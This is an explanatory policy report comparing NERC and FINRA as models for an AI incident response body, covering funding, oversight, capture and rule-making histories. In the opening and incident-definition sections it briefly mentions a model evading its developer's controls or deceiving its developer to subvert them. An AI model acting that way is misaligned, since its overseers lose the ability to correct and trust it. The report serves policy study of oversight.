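# Supervised Self-Regulatory Organizations such as NERC and FINRA as Templates for AI Incident Response

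## What a supervised self-regulatory organization is, and what an AI incident body must do

A supervised self-regulatory organization (SRO) is a private, industry-funded body that writes and enforces binding rules for its industry under a government agency that can overrule it. US examples include the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which examines and disciplines stockbrokers under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which does similar work for the power grid under the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC). In 2026, Google, people in the US government and the head of Google DeepMind proposed such a body for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Its jobs would include dealing with incidents, such as the theft of a model or a model that evades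 its developer's controls. The companies would pay for it, which raises the old question of whether a body can police the firms that fund it.

### Three marks of the form

The SEC's 2004 *Concept Release Concerning Self-Regulation* explained that every US broker-dealer, a firm that trades securities for customers or on its own account, must belong to an SRO. A broker therefore cannot leave FINRA to avoid its rules and continue trading.

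The industry pays for a supervised self-regulatory organization through assessments, which are mandatory fees that need the government's approval. FINRA runs on member fees and takes no tax money. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, puts FINRA's budget at $1.3 billion, almost as large as the SEC's.

A government agency supervises the organization and can overrule it. The agency approves the organization's rules and its budget or fees, and hears appeals from its decisions. The extent of its power varies. The SEC can add, delete or amend FINRA's rules, revoke its registration, and remove its officers and directors, according to *Remarks* (Cook, 2017), a speech by FINRA's chief executive to a conference at Columbia University. A less powerful agency can only remand a proposed rule, which means sending it back for rewriting without changing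 the text itself. The Constitution also requires that the agency have some power to overrule, because under the private nondelegation doctrine a private body may exercise government power only if an agency stays in control of it.

The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *The Dynamics of Self Regulatory Adjudication* (2025) describes SROs as private nonprofits and "governmental deputies" at once. They sit between two more familiar arrangements:

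| | Voluntary trade association | Supervised SRO | Government agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must belong | Nobody; members can leave | Every firm the law covers | No membership; the law binds firms directly |
| Who pays | Members, through dues they choose to pay | The industry, through compulsory fees | Usually Congress, year by year |
| Who writes the rules | Members, who may ignore them | The organization, with the agency's approval | The agency, within its statute |
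| Who can overrule it | Its own members | The supervising agency, then the courts | Congress and the courts |
| Examples | Frontier Model Forum | FINRA, NERC | SEC, FERC |

According to Thomas, every major frontier lab except xAI belonged to the Frontier Model Forum in April 2026, and the Forum already coordinates some risk management among them. It has no statutory authority or government overseer, and labs can choose not to join. NERC began similarly, as a voluntary council that relied on peer pressure. *Evolution of Electric Reliability Organization Model* (First and Faugust, 2025) traces how NERC borrowed the SEC's design and how Congress made the system mandatory in 2005.

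Advocates give four main reasons for preferring an SRO to a government agency. An SRO can involve people from the industry, who know how it works from day to day, in writing its rules. It can pay market wages because government salary limits don't apply. It can also move quickly. Thomas notes that minor changes to FINRA's rules take effect on publication, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse them. Finally, an SRO is funded by fees, which come in whether or not Congress passes a budget. Cook, FINRA's chief executive, makes several of these points, but he told the conference that his position kept him from being an objective judge of them. Congress extended the model to brokers in 1938 to save money, saying that direct regulation would mean "a large increase in the expenditure of public funds".

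### From first report to new rule

An incident response body is an organization that receives incident reports, warns others, coordinates containment and publishes lessons. The law has no single definition of an incident. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) compares the main definitions. The EU AI Act covers "serious incidents" that have already done harm, for example by killing someone or disrupting critical infrastructure, and gives firms between 2 and 15 days to report them. California's SB 53 gives frontier developers 15 days, or 24 hours where people face an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It also covers one kind of event before any harm occurs, in which a model deceives its developer to subvert controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. New York has adopted California's definition.

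The United States still has no national AI incident body. The nearest candidate is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department unit that tests AI models. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) notes that CAISI has no mandate to compel incident reports or enforce any rules about them.

A body that did the whole job would have seven tasks, roughly in this order:

1. Receive reports. Many will come in on trust, but firms have reason to hide the worst, so those need a legal duty.
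2. Judge severity. This takes expertise and good information more than power.
3. Warn others who may face the same danger. Trust is enough.
4. Coordinate containment. Trust will do while the developer cooperates. Stopping one that refuses takes legal power.
5. Investigate. The investigator needs a legal right to the evidence, but no power to punish.
6. Publish lessons. This runs on trust, because people stop reporting if publication exposes them.
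7. Change the rules. Only legal power makes a new rule binding.

In the services framework of FIRST, the international forum of computer security incident response teams, accepting reports is a team's most important task. The case for making some reports compulsory comes from older industries. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) reviews nine of them. It cites an estimate by Rajan, Kramer and Kesselheim that 90% of the reports in MedWatch, a central database of the US Food and Drug Administration, come from device manufacturers with a legal duty to report. The wording of the duty also matters. Some state laws exempted thefts of encrypted data from breach notification, and companies then did not report them even when the thief had also taken the encryption key. Kesari found that consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in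 states that closed this gap.

A legal duty to report still misses whatever the firm has not noticed, and most near misses. Automated monitoring fills only part of the gap. Yan and colleagues, cited by Sidhu and colleagues, found that people reported 38.3% of incidents in generative AI cloud services. The usual model for voluntary reporting is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which has received more than two million reports since 1975. NASA, rather than the aviation regulator, runs the system and removes identities from the reports. The regulator cannot use the reports for enforcement, with some exceptions. A railroad version modelled on it attracted only 23 of 800 companies. Wei and Heim think AI developers may be as hard to persuade, since they compete fiercely and guard their technical details. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) favours combining mandatory reporting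 for developers with voluntary reporting for users.

The severity of an AI incident is harder to judge than that of a plane crash. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes eight criteria, applied in sequence, and tests them on ten incidents. Five were classed as needing an international response, two as alerts and three as discards. One criterion immediately escalates certain events, even if no one has yet been harmed: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and loss of the developer's control. California's law counts a theft of weights as an incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, and by then it is probably too late to contain the stolen copy.

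Another of the eight criteria groups small incidents that share a cause. At the peak of one episode, Grok, xAI's chatbot, produced about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour. Gomez and colleagues rate a single image as minor to moderate but escalated the episode as a whole. Its highest rating in any category of harm on their quantified scale was Level 3 of 5, below their threshold, so they seem to have relied partly on judgement outside the scale.

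Warning and containment go better if people have settled their roles beforehand. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* adapts a scheme from cybersecurity policy in which a finder reports a problem, a coordinator ranks and routes the report, and a group of defenders acts on a prepared plan, for instance by cutting a system off from the network. The defenders are independent of the lab that reported the problem. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) treats rehearsal as part of response capacity, and its indicators include emergency exercises with AI scenarios. The content of a warning also needs care, because news of a safety hazard helps everyone who runs a similar system, while details of a security flaw may also help an attacker.

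Trust is not enough when someone has to switch off a system. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), effective response depends on clear authority to take disruptive steps such as disabling an application or pausing fine-tuning (the further training of an existing model). Management has that authority inside a company, but an outside body has it only if the law grants it. Without it, the body can only ask a developer to act, and the developer can refuse.

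The tasks conflict most in investigation, because learning requires people to speak freely and the prospect of a fine discourages that. Wei and Heim found that reporting systems rarely serve both learning and punishment, and suggest that each goal may need its own system. Aviation goes further and separates the institutions. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents but does not regulate. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that without this separation, operators tend to suppress incident reports or regulators tend to politicise them. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, has suggested an investigative safety board for AI.

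An SRO does not fit this pattern easily, because it writes rules and fines its members. If it also took in safety reports, it would need a firewall, meaning rules that keep the reported information away from the staff who investigate and fine firms. EU aviation law is a somewhat encouraging example. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) describes the law as combining compulsory and voluntary reports with the removal of identities and non-punitive treatment of the person who reports. The paper also recommends that standard reports use fixed categories rather than narrative text, with each category broad enough to cover several incidents. This protects the firms involved but leaves less detail for anyone trying to learn from the record.

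An SRO's advantage comes at the last step, because it can turn the lesson of an incident into a binding rule once its supervising agency agrees. The National Transportation Safety Board can find the cause of an accident but cannot make such a rule.

### Industry capture and political control

Industry capture occurs when a regulator serves the firms it regulates rather than the public. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, count industry influence as capture only if it produces an outcome against the public interest, so a developer can teach a regulator how its models work without capturing it, and may serve the public by doing so. Most of the 17 AI policy experts they interviewed in early 2024 feared that capture would bring weak rules or none, and worried less about the textbook case, in which established firms welcome heavy rules that keep newcomers out.

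The most obvious way for members to influence an SRO is through money. In 2003 a single member supplied about 47% of the transaction charges at one US exchange, the NSX, and the SEC warned that such dependence could make an SRO slow to enforce its rules against its largest members. Members can also gain influence through votes and board seats, since whoever fills the board decides which rules get written and who runs the staff. To limit this influence, FINRA gives a majority of board seats to public governors, who have no material business tie to the industry.

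Influence through information is harder to prevent. A regulator of frontier AI would learn much of what it knows from the developers, who can choose what to show and how to frame it. Interviewees identified this as a channel of influence in nine of the 17 interviews. Staff careers are a less visible channel. An examiner who came from the industry may share its assumptions, and one who hopes for a job there has a reason to be lenient. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) adds that capture is easier where technology changes fast, firms know more than their regulators and a few companies hold most of the resources, all of which is true of frontier AI. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* gives a finer breakdown, reporting 27 patterns of corporate capture.

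The SRO model relies on a supervising agency to guard against capture by the industry. A study that the SEC sponsored between 1961 and 1963 concluded that SROs naturally tend to protect their members, and that their regulatory work weakens without vigilant pressure from above. But supervision also creates a risk that politicians will control the body through the agency. An agency that can remove a director for shielding the industry can also remove one for displeasing the White House. An administration could use this power to punish a developer for reasons unrelated to safety, or to suppress an embarrassing incident report. Wei and Heim describe a milder form of the problem, in which regulators avoid asking for incident reports that might reflect badly on themselves. A weaker agency would reduce the political risk but leave more room for capture, so no level of oversight eliminates both.

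Where a particular body stands between the two dangers depends on its design and its history, which six questions bring out:

1. Who must join?
2. Who pays?
3. Who writes the rules?
4. Who can overrule them?
5. Who sees incident reports?
6. What happened when the body failed?

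## NERC: binding grid standards under federal oversight

NERC's rules cover the US bulk-power system, which consists of the power plants and high-voltage lines that supply local networks. For almost forty years, NERC and its predecessor could not enforce such rules. Congress made them enforceable only after a blackout in which utilities had broken them.

### From peer pressure to law

After the Northeast blackout of 1965, utilities formed the National Electric Reliability Council in 1968 on the advice of the Federal Power Commission, FERC's predecessor. Members submitted technical criteria, and the Council turned them into voluntary rules. First and Faugust, two FERC lawyers who reviewed the system's history for the Energy Bar Association's journal, write that only peer pressure and mutual self-interest made members comply. Members shared this interest because a failure on one company's lines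 can spread to its neighbours.

Competition came to the electricity business in the 1990s, and the Council's advisers lost confidence in voluntary rules. In December 1997 an expert panel recommended that the Council become a body with power to enforce binding standards. A Department of Energy task force largely agreed. The Council then led the drafting of a bill, which its board approved in February 1999. Enron and trade associations for utilities and large customers backed it. Several bills in Congress included its language, but none passed.

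On August 14, 2003, a blackout cut power to more than 50 million people in eight states and parts of Canada, at a cost of about $10 billion. Investigators found that utilities had violated NERC's standards and that the violations contributed directly to the blackout. Two years later Congress added section 215 to the Federal Power Act, using NERC's text almost word for word. The industry had therefore largely written the law that now governs it, years before the blackout made it politically possible.

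Section 215 lets FERC certify one "electric reliability organization" to write and enforce standards. The organization must be independent but give the industry fair representation. It must also spread its charges fairly among electricity users, follow fair procedures when it imposes penalties, and let the public comment on draft standards. FERC certified NERC in 2006. Until then FERC had mainly regulated energy markets, so it had to set up an Office of Electric Reliability with engineers who could judge NERC's work. Within about eighteen months, FERC had built that office, certified NERC and approved a first set of 83 standards.

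NERC's standards bind only the companies on its register, which lists the owners, operators and users of the grid by function. A company whose function is not listed has no duties under the standards, however much damage it could do.

### How a standard becomes binding

CIP-003-11, a recent cybersecurity standard, illustrates the usual pace of the process. NERC ranks the grid's computer systems by how much harm their loss could cause. Most rank as "low impact" and face the fewest requirements. In an October 2022 review, NERC warned that an attacker could compromise many low-impact systems at once, and recommended extra controls.

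A proposal like this begins as a formal request. NERC's standards committee accepts it and appoints a drafting team made up largely of industry engineers. The team publishes drafts for comment and then puts the text to a ballot.

Voters belong to segments, such as transmission owners, generators, large customers and government bodies. Under NERC's long-standing formula, a segment with ten or more voters carries one full vote, which is split in proportion to how its members voted. A smaller segment carries a tenth of a vote per member. Suppose 300 transmission owners split evenly and 12 large customers all vote yes. The owners add half a vote to each side and the customers add a whole vote in favour, so the 12 customers carry as much weight as the 300 owners. To pass, a standard needs two thirds of the weighted total, and three quarters of the ballot pool must take part. NERC (2026) reminded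 voters in August that a company and its affiliates count as one member within a segment. But a utility that owns lines, power plants and a retail business can vote in several segments.

NERC's board of trustees votes next. The trustees must be independent of the industry, although a committee of members' representatives elects them. The standard then goes to FERC, which can approve or remand it but, unlike the SEC, cannot rewrite it.

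NERC filed CIP-003-11 with FERC in December 2024. FERC proposed to approve it in September 2025 and approved it in March 2026, in *Order No. 918; Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-003-11* (2026). The approval came fifteen months after the filing and almost three and a half years after the review that identified the danger.

The new standard requires utilities to authenticate remote users, protect their login details in transit, and detect malicious traffic. Only four parties commented on FERC's proposal: NERC, a group of six trade associations, and two individuals from outside the industry. NERC and the trade associations wanted FERC to approve the standard unchanged. The individuals objected that detecting an intruder achieves little if nobody has to respond, and one asked FERC to remand the standard so that NERC could add response requirements. FERC had the power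 to insist on such requirements but declined. It found NERC's choice to leave them out reasonable, noted that utilities must already have incident response plans, and encouraged NERC to cover response times in future guidance.

FERC can also order NERC, under section 215(d)(5), to submit a standard on "a specific matter" by a set deadline. This power matters most when the industry would rather have no rule at all. In 2023 FERC used it to demand standards for inverter-based resources, meaning solar, wind and battery plants that connect to the grid through power electronics. The work was so large that FERC allowed NERC to submit the standards in three batches, and NERC filed the second in November 2025, according to FERC (2026). Even under such an order, the drafting team writes the text and the segments vote on it. If the voters block a standard that FERC has ordered, NERC's rules let the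 trustees step in, as they did in August 2024 for one of the inverter standards.

Once a standard is in force, six regional entities do most of the monitoring and enforcement under authority delegated by NERC. FERC can also enforce standards independently. Congress set the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation per day, and inflation adjustments had raised it to about $1.58 million by 2025. Actual penalties are usually far lower. One of the largest came in January 2019, when NERC sent FERC a $10 million settlement covering 127 violations of its cybersecurity standards. NERC withheld the companies' names. This keeps attackers from learning which companies are weak targets, but it also makes it hard for the public to tell whether the enforcer is being lenient.

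### Who pays, and what they ask for

Load-serving entities, the utilities that supply final customers, fund NERC and the regional entities by paying assessments, and they pass the cost on in electricity bills. A regional entity's board approves its budget first, then NERC's trustees do, and FERC usually rules in October or November, according to *draft 2027 business plan and budget available for review and comment* (2026) from MRO, the regional entity for much of the Midwest. FERC accepted the 2026 budgets of NERC and all six regional entities on October 30, 2025, according to WECC, the regional entity for the West.

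RTO Insider's *FERC Approves ERO 2024 Budgets* reported a combined budget of $279.3 million for 2024. NERC's own assessments were $78 million in 2022, and it plans to raise them to $153 million in 2029, with increases of 10.3% a year from 2027. That implies about $114 million for 2026, compared with $26.2 million for MRO. These figures suggest that the six regional entities together spend more than NERC does.

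The figures on NERC's assessments come from those who pay them. In July 2026 the American Public Power Association and two allied groups, which represent publicly owned utilities, commented on NERC's draft 2027 budget. They asked NERC to hold the yearly increase slightly below 10%, tie large investments to measurable results, and postpone lower-priority work. They also asked how data centre growth would change each utility's share.

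This pressure is fairly gentle. Trimming the increase from 10.3% to just under 10% would save well under $1 million in the first year, and the associations said they did not oppose spending that reliability or security justified. Their comments on how NERC uses the money may matter more. They said its cybersecurity work, including threat intelligence and AI security, might duplicate work that federal agencies are also funding. An AI incident response body would do similar work. NERC also runs the E-ISAC, the hub where grid companies exchange threat reports.

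The payers can object in public, but they cannot withhold the money once FERC has approved the budget. NERC does not always accept their arguments, and in July 2024 it refused the associations' request to write affordability into its long-term strategy. FERC puts a different kind of pressure on NERC. When it approved the 2024 budgets, Commissioner James Danly called for a significant improvement in "speed and agility".

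### Alerts before rules

Because standards take years, NERC also sends alerts, which come in three levels. ReliabilityFirst's *NERC Alert*, a guide from another regional entity, sets them out:

| Level | Name | Must the recipient reply? | What it contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Industry Advisory | No | Information about a possible problem |
| 2 | Recommendation to Industry | Yes | Specific actions that NERC recommends |
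| 3 | Essential Action | Yes | Actions that NERC considers essential; the trustees must approve the alert first |

Even a Level 3 alert does not require anyone to take the actions it lists. NERC's *Essential Action to Industry* (2026), the Level 3 alert on data centres, stated that recipients would not be penalized for not taking these actions. Recipients did have to acknowledge the alert within a week and report by August 3 on what they had done. NERC then combines the answers and gives FERC an anonymized report.

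The arrangement falls between advice and regulation. A company must answer NERC's question even if it ignores the recommendation, so NERC learns how exposed the industry is and can use the answers to justify a binding standard. The process is also quick. NERC sent the data centre alert to trade groups and FERC for comment on April 7, 2026, to the trustees on April 16, and to the industry on May 4.

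### Cold weather: twelve years from freeze to rule

In February 2011, a freeze in Texas and the Southwest disabled power plants and led to rolling blackouts. Staff from FERC and NERC investigated together and recommended that plant owners prepare their equipment for winter. NERC then issued voluntary guidance. FERC could have ordered a binding standard at this point but did not.

Generating equipment failed in the cold again in 2014. NERC again explained how it had failed, and Texas grid operators ignored its recommendations, according to a Texas Tribune investigation that legal scholars later cited. NERC began work on binding requirements only after another cold-weather failure in January 2018.

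It had not finished when a far worse storm hit Texas and neighbouring states in February 2021. People died of hypothermia, of carbon monoxide poisoning, and in house fires started by wood-burning stoves. The Texas comptroller counted at least 210 deaths and put the economic cost at $80 billion to $130 billion.

FERC approved the first binding requirements for winter preparation in August 2021, and they took effect in April 2023, twelve years after the 2011 freeze. Stronger rules came faster after the Texas disaster. FERC and NERC staff published a joint report on it in November 2021, and FERC sped up its approval of further standards in February 2023, as S&P Global reported. FERC approved two more standards on February 15, 2024, according to Troutman Energy Report's *NERC News*.

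NERC still needed a stopgap after another severe cold spell in late 2022. In May 2023 it issued its first Level 3 alert, which required owners of power plants and transmission lines to report their plans for the following winter.

The investigators found the cause within months of the 2011 freeze and made a sound recommendation. The failure came at the last of an incident body's seven tasks, turning a lesson into a rule. NERC and FERC both had the power to start that process but left the matter to voluntary action for most of a decade.

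### Data centres: an alert, a deadline and a ballot

A large data centre can disturb the grid by disconnecting from it. When a fault briefly lowers the voltage, protective equipment may switch the whole site to backup power. If many sites do this at once, the grid loses a lot of demand within seconds, and the surplus power pushes up voltage and frequency. Engineers call a site's ability to stay connected during such a dip "ride-through".

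According to NERC's *Agenda Board of Trustees Meeting* (2026), NERC had analysed many such events since 2022, and grid planners' studies had not predicted them. NERC issued a Level 2 alert in September 2025. The replies showed that grid companies generally lacked adequate procedures for these loads, so NERC issued a Level 3 alert, only the third in its history.

The May 2026 alert lists seven essential actions, including collecting better technical data from data centres, testing each site before it goes into service, and installing recorders that capture how a site behaves during a disturbance. But NERC could address the alert only to grid companies, because data centres were not on its register. It had to ask utilities to obtain information and cooperation from customers that NERC had no authority over.

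NERC was already working on a standard. According to its *Large Loads Action Plan* (2026), its standards committee accepted the request and appointed a drafting team on March 18, 2026, and a 30-day comment period opened on April 1. NERC promised FERC a first set of standards by December 31. On July 16, FERC made that deadline mandatory in its *Order Directing the North American Electric Reliability Corporation to File Reliability Standard(s)* (2026), explaining that it wanted "greater certainty than provided by voluntary timelines".

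Six days later, data centres in Northern Virginia tripped offline and 3.8 gigawatts of demand disappeared, about as much as four large nuclear reactors produce. *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements* (Howland, 2026) reports that PJM, the regional grid operator, called it the largest such event in its history. At that point, no binding NERC standard covered the data centres themselves.

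In August NERC published three new draft standards and revisions of two existing ones. The first new draft covers connecting a data centre to the grid, the second covers exchanging information while it runs, and the third covers coordinating its protective equipment and monitoring disturbances. NERC also raised its proposed thresholds for registering data centres, from 20 megawatts and a 60-kilovolt connection in May to 50 megawatts and 100 kilovolts by late August (NERC, 2026).

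After a round of public comment, NERC raised its registration thresholds, exempting smaller sites. A captured regulator might make such a change, but so might a sensible one with limited staff, and NERC said it wanted the first standards to "move the needle the most". The new threshold would miss most of the demand lost in the July event only if the sites involved were much smaller than usual.

Walton (2026) reported in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* that the standards had passed their final ballot by mid-October. NERC submitted its proposal to FERC in November, according to Patel (2026) in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*. The filing came about eight months after the request was accepted, and in early December it was still a proposal. NERC plans more standards for 2027, and FERC wants a schedule for them by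 March 1. Frontier developers that own large data centres would then be on NERC's register as grid users.

### Does the model favour incumbents?

Macey, Welton and Wiseman argue in *Grid Reliability in the Electric Era* (2024) that the conditions that once justified self-regulation of the grid have disappeared. They say self-regulation works when an industry has expertise that the government lacks, its members have reasons to police one another, and its interests match the public's. Regulated monopolies nearly met these conditions. A utility could recover the cost of a reliability investment from its customers and earn a return on it, so it had little reason to resist a costly standard. It also had reason to watch its neighbours, because their failures could black out its own territory. Regulators also knew who was responsible when the power failed.

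Competition weakened all of this. A power plant that sells into a market may not recover the cost of preparing for a rare storm, and many companies now share responsibility for a blackout. Wind, solar and batteries also require knowledge that NERC's traditional members have less of. Macey and colleagues conclude that NERC favours incumbents. They argue that it prefers plants that run constantly and that its outdated standards help justify market rules that suit fossil fuels. They want more direct government oversight, but they grant that NERC did an admirable job for decades and that expertise remains the best argument for it.

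First and Faugust give a more favourable account. They describe a system that began with rigid rules and has become more flexible, concentrating on the largest risks while FERC kept real control. FERC let NERC try new methods of writing and enforcing standards, but insisted on transparency and on its own right to demand changes. First and Faugust see this adaptability as the model's main strength as the grid faces extreme weather, cyberattacks and new kinds of equipment. Both work in the office of FERC's general counsel, so although they write in their own names, they are partly assessing their employer's record.

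The cold-weather case supports the critics' argument about incentives. The owners of existing plants would have paid for winter preparation, they vote on NERC's standards, and for years they were subject only to guidance. The case gives less support to the claim that NERC lacked expertise, since its staff understood the problem in 2011. It also weakens the argument for relying on FERC to fix such problems, because FERC had the power to order a standard and waited too. Defenders can point to the period after 2021, when the joint inquiry led to a series of binding rules in less than three years.

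The data centre case looks better for the defenders, though it also fits the incumbency critique. NERC identified a new danger, proposed to extend its register to a new kind of company, and got standards through a ballot in months under a federal deadline. But the utilities and plant owners who dominate the ballot were voting mainly on duties for newcomers, and those duties would protect the voters' own equipment. NERC was slower with the cold-weather rules, which would cost its established members money. A frontier AI body would resemble the cold-weather case more closely, because the developers with a say in its rules would also pay to comply with them.

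Two cases cannot prove the pattern, and the inverter standards count against a simple version of it. Those standards apply to owners of solar, wind and battery plants, who are also newcomers, and would have protected the incumbents. Yet NERC still needed an order from FERC in 2023, and its trustees had to intervene the following year before voters would approve one of the standards.

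## FINRA: compulsory membership and discipline under the SEC

The SEC has more power over FINRA than FERC has over NERC, so FINRA is a good test of whether a stronger supervising agency prevents capture. FINRA is also much larger than NERC. In 2025 it oversaw about 3,200 firms and the 630,000 people registered to work for them, according to FINRA's *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026).

### How membership became compulsory

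The crash of 1929 badly damaged the reputation of dealers who traded securities outside the stock exchanges. In 1933 they formed a committee to publish good practices, and a voluntary national organization succeeded it in 1936. According to the SEC, its officials and leading investment bankers came to agree that such a group needed legal status to do its job. The Maloney Act of 1938 let associations of dealers register with the SEC as self-regulators. The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), which later became FINRA, registered under the act. The law allows others to register, but FINRA is still the only such association, according to the SEC staff memo *Current Regulatory Model for Trading Venues and for Market Data Dissemination* (2015).

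Membership was voluntary at first, but staying out was expensive. The law let the association forbid its members to give outside dealers better prices than the general public got, and dealers depended on discounts from one another. Even so, about 1,000 of the 5,785 registered firms were not members in 1962. The SEC later regulated such firms directly, through a program called SECO.

Congress ended that alternative with *Public Law 98-38* (1983), which required nearly every broker-dealer to join. The SEC described the legislation in its annual report as a joint effort with the NASD. The industry's own body therefore helped secure the law that made its membership compulsory, much as NERC's predecessor drafted the bill that gave NERC its powers.

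A new firm must now register with the SEC and join FINRA. Under the U.S. Code's *Registration and regulation of brokers and dealers*, a firm's SEC registration takes effect only once it has joined a registered association, and trading securities without membership is unlawful. The main exception covers firms that trade only on an exchange to which they belong, and in 2023 the SEC narrowed a related exemption that had let some high-speed trading firms stay out of FINRA. If FINRA rejects a firm, the firm can appeal to the SEC, which can order FINRA to admit it. An expelled firm has no other association to join and must stop doing business with the public.

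Congress strengthened the SEC's authority over self-regulatory organizations with *Public Law 94-29* (1975). One stated aim was to make that authority uniform. Stock exchanges had previously been free to adopt any rule that did not conflict with the existing statute. The new law required them to file rule changes with the SEC, which had to approve many of these changes before they took effect.

The last step came in 2007, when the NASD absorbed the New York Stock Exchange's regulation of member firms. Many large firms had belonged to both organizations, and so answered to two rulebooks and two enforcement staffs. The combined body opened as FINRA on July 30, according to its announcement, *NASD and NYSE Member Regulation Combine* (2007). By then the NASD had sold its stake in the Nasdaq stock market, which it had owned during a price-fixing scandal in the 1990s.

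### How a rule changes

FINRA's staff usually consult committees of member firms before drafting a rule, and the board must approve the proposal before it goes to the SEC. For example, the NASD filed the new by-laws it needed for the merger on March 19, 2007, and the SEC published them for comment a week later. The SEC received 80 letters from 72 commenters (SEC, 2007). The NASD replied to the letters in May and again in July. The SEC approved the by-laws on July 26, about four months after the filing, whereas CIP-003-11, the NERC cybersecurity standard, spent fifteen months at FERC.

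Congress has since set firmer deadlines. The U.S. Code's *Registration, responsibilities, and oversight of self-regulatory organizations* gives the SEC 45 days from publication, extendable to 90, to approve a proposal, reject it, or open proceedings on whether to reject it. If the SEC opens proceedings, it must decide within 180 days of publication, or 240 with an extension. If it misses its deadline, the proposal takes effect. The SEC must also approve any rule that is consistent with the securities laws, so it cannot reject one merely because it would prefer a stricter one.

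Minor changes follow a faster track and take effect before the SEC has reviewed them. This track covers interpretations of existing rules, administrative matters and fees. The SEC can suspend a change within 60 days and open full proceedings. For fees, the SEC's approval therefore works more like a right to object.

In an emergency, a rule can also take effect immediately if the SEC considers this necessary to protect investors, orderly markets or customers' money, and FINRA completes the normal filing afterwards. NERC's closest equivalent, the Level 3 alert, does not require anyone to act. The emergency route may be the most useful part of the securities model for a body that responds to incidents, because it could turn a lesson from an incident into a binding rule within days.

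If FINRA will not propose a rule that the SEC wants, the SEC can write it. The statute allows the SEC to "abrogate, add to, and delete from" FINRA's rules. The SEC must first publish the text and its reasons, and hear objections in writing and in person. The new text then counts as FINRA's rule, not the SEC's, so FINRA has to enforce it like its other rules.

The SEC can also censure FINRA itself, limit its activities, and suspend its registration for up to a year or revoke it. It can remove a director or officer who has willfully broken the law, willfully abused their authority, or failed without good reason to enforce the rules. Each of these actions requires a hearing and findings on the record. This makes it harder for an administration to dismiss a FINRA director over a political disagreement, but the SEC can still apply pressure informally.

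The SEC seems to have usually relied on informal pressure. In the 1980s GAO, the audit office of Congress, found that the SEC seldom used its extra sanctions against self-regulatory organizations and preferred to negotiate. It also found that the SEC's oversight staff had shrunk while the number of firms grew. The threat of revoking FINRA's registration is hard to believe because the SEC would then have to supervise thousands of firms itself.

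### From examination to federal court

A disciplinary case often begins with an examination. FINRA carried out 970 routine examinations in 2025, enough to cover about 30% of its members. It also worked on more than 6,500 examinations and investigations with a specific cause, such as a complaint or a suspicious trade.

If the staff find a violation, they can close the matter informally or send it to enforcement lawyers. Most formal cases settle. The firm signs a letter accepting a penalty and giving up its right to a hearing, usually without admitting or denying the findings. FINRA's *Disciplinary Actions December 2025* (2025) describes a typical case, in which Hoopoe Capital Markets, a Boston firm, accepted a censure and a $20,000 fine for selling five private share offerings without filing the offering documents with FINRA.

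A firm that contests the charges goes before a hearing panel. The chair is a hearing officer, a FINRA lawyer whose office is separate from the enforcement staff. The other two panelists normally come from the industry. Either side can appeal to FINRA's National Adjudicatory Council, whose members come from inside and outside the industry. The council also maintains the guidelines that panels use to set penalties. FINRA's board can choose to review a case before the decision becomes final.

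The firm then has 30 days to ask the SEC for a review. The SEC checks whether the firm did what FINRA found it did, whether this broke the rules, and whether FINRA applied the rules consistently with the securities laws. It can uphold the penalty, send the case back to FINRA, or set the penalty aside. A firm that loses at the SEC can go to a federal court of appeals.

Under the statute, an appeal does not automatically suspend the penalty. This matters most for an expelled firm, which may go out of business before it can win its appeal. In a case brought by Alpine Securities, a federal appeals court ruled in 2024 that FINRA probably cannot expel a firm before the SEC can review the decision.

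The SEC's review protects firms from harsh treatment better than it protects the public from lenient treatment. The SEC can cancel or reduce a penalty it finds "excessive or oppressive", but the statute does not let it increase one. If the SEC thinks FINRA was too lenient, it has to bring its own case against the broker or proceed against FINRA for failing to enforce the rules. Both require far more work than changing a penalty on appeal, so the review is weakest against leniency, the kind of error a captured regulator would make.

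### The recent enforcement record

The table combines the figures for 2020 to 2024 in FINRA's *Key Statistics* with those for 2025 in its annual report.

| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms expelled | 2 | 1 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Firms suspended | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| People barred | 246 | 269 | 227 | 178 | 182 | 187 |
| People suspended | 375 | 386 | 328 | 257 | 354 | 235 |
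| Restitution ordered ($ million) | 25.2 | 47.0 | 26.2 | 7.5 | 24.0 | 17.1 |

FINRA rarely expels a firm, and the 187 people it barred in 2025 were about three in every 10,000 on its register. Many more firms leave by other routes. InvestmentNews' *FINRA industry snapshot shows broker headcount growth as dual registration dominates* (2026) reports that 163 firms left in 2025 and 98 joined, bringing the year-end total to 3,184.

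The number of cases has also fallen. ThinkAdvisor (2026) reported that the law firm Eversheds Sutherland counted 431 disciplinary actions in 2025, 22% fewer than the year before. By the firm's count, fines rose from $59 million to $75 million. But $26 million of that came from one fine against Robinhood Securities, and without it the total would have dropped by about 15%, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA last year continued its decline in regulatory actions against broker-dealers*. Brian Rubin, one of the Eversheds partners who made the count, attributed the decline in cases partly to a strong stock market and a shrinking number of firms. He also said FINRA had been working with firms to resolve problems without formal enforcement.

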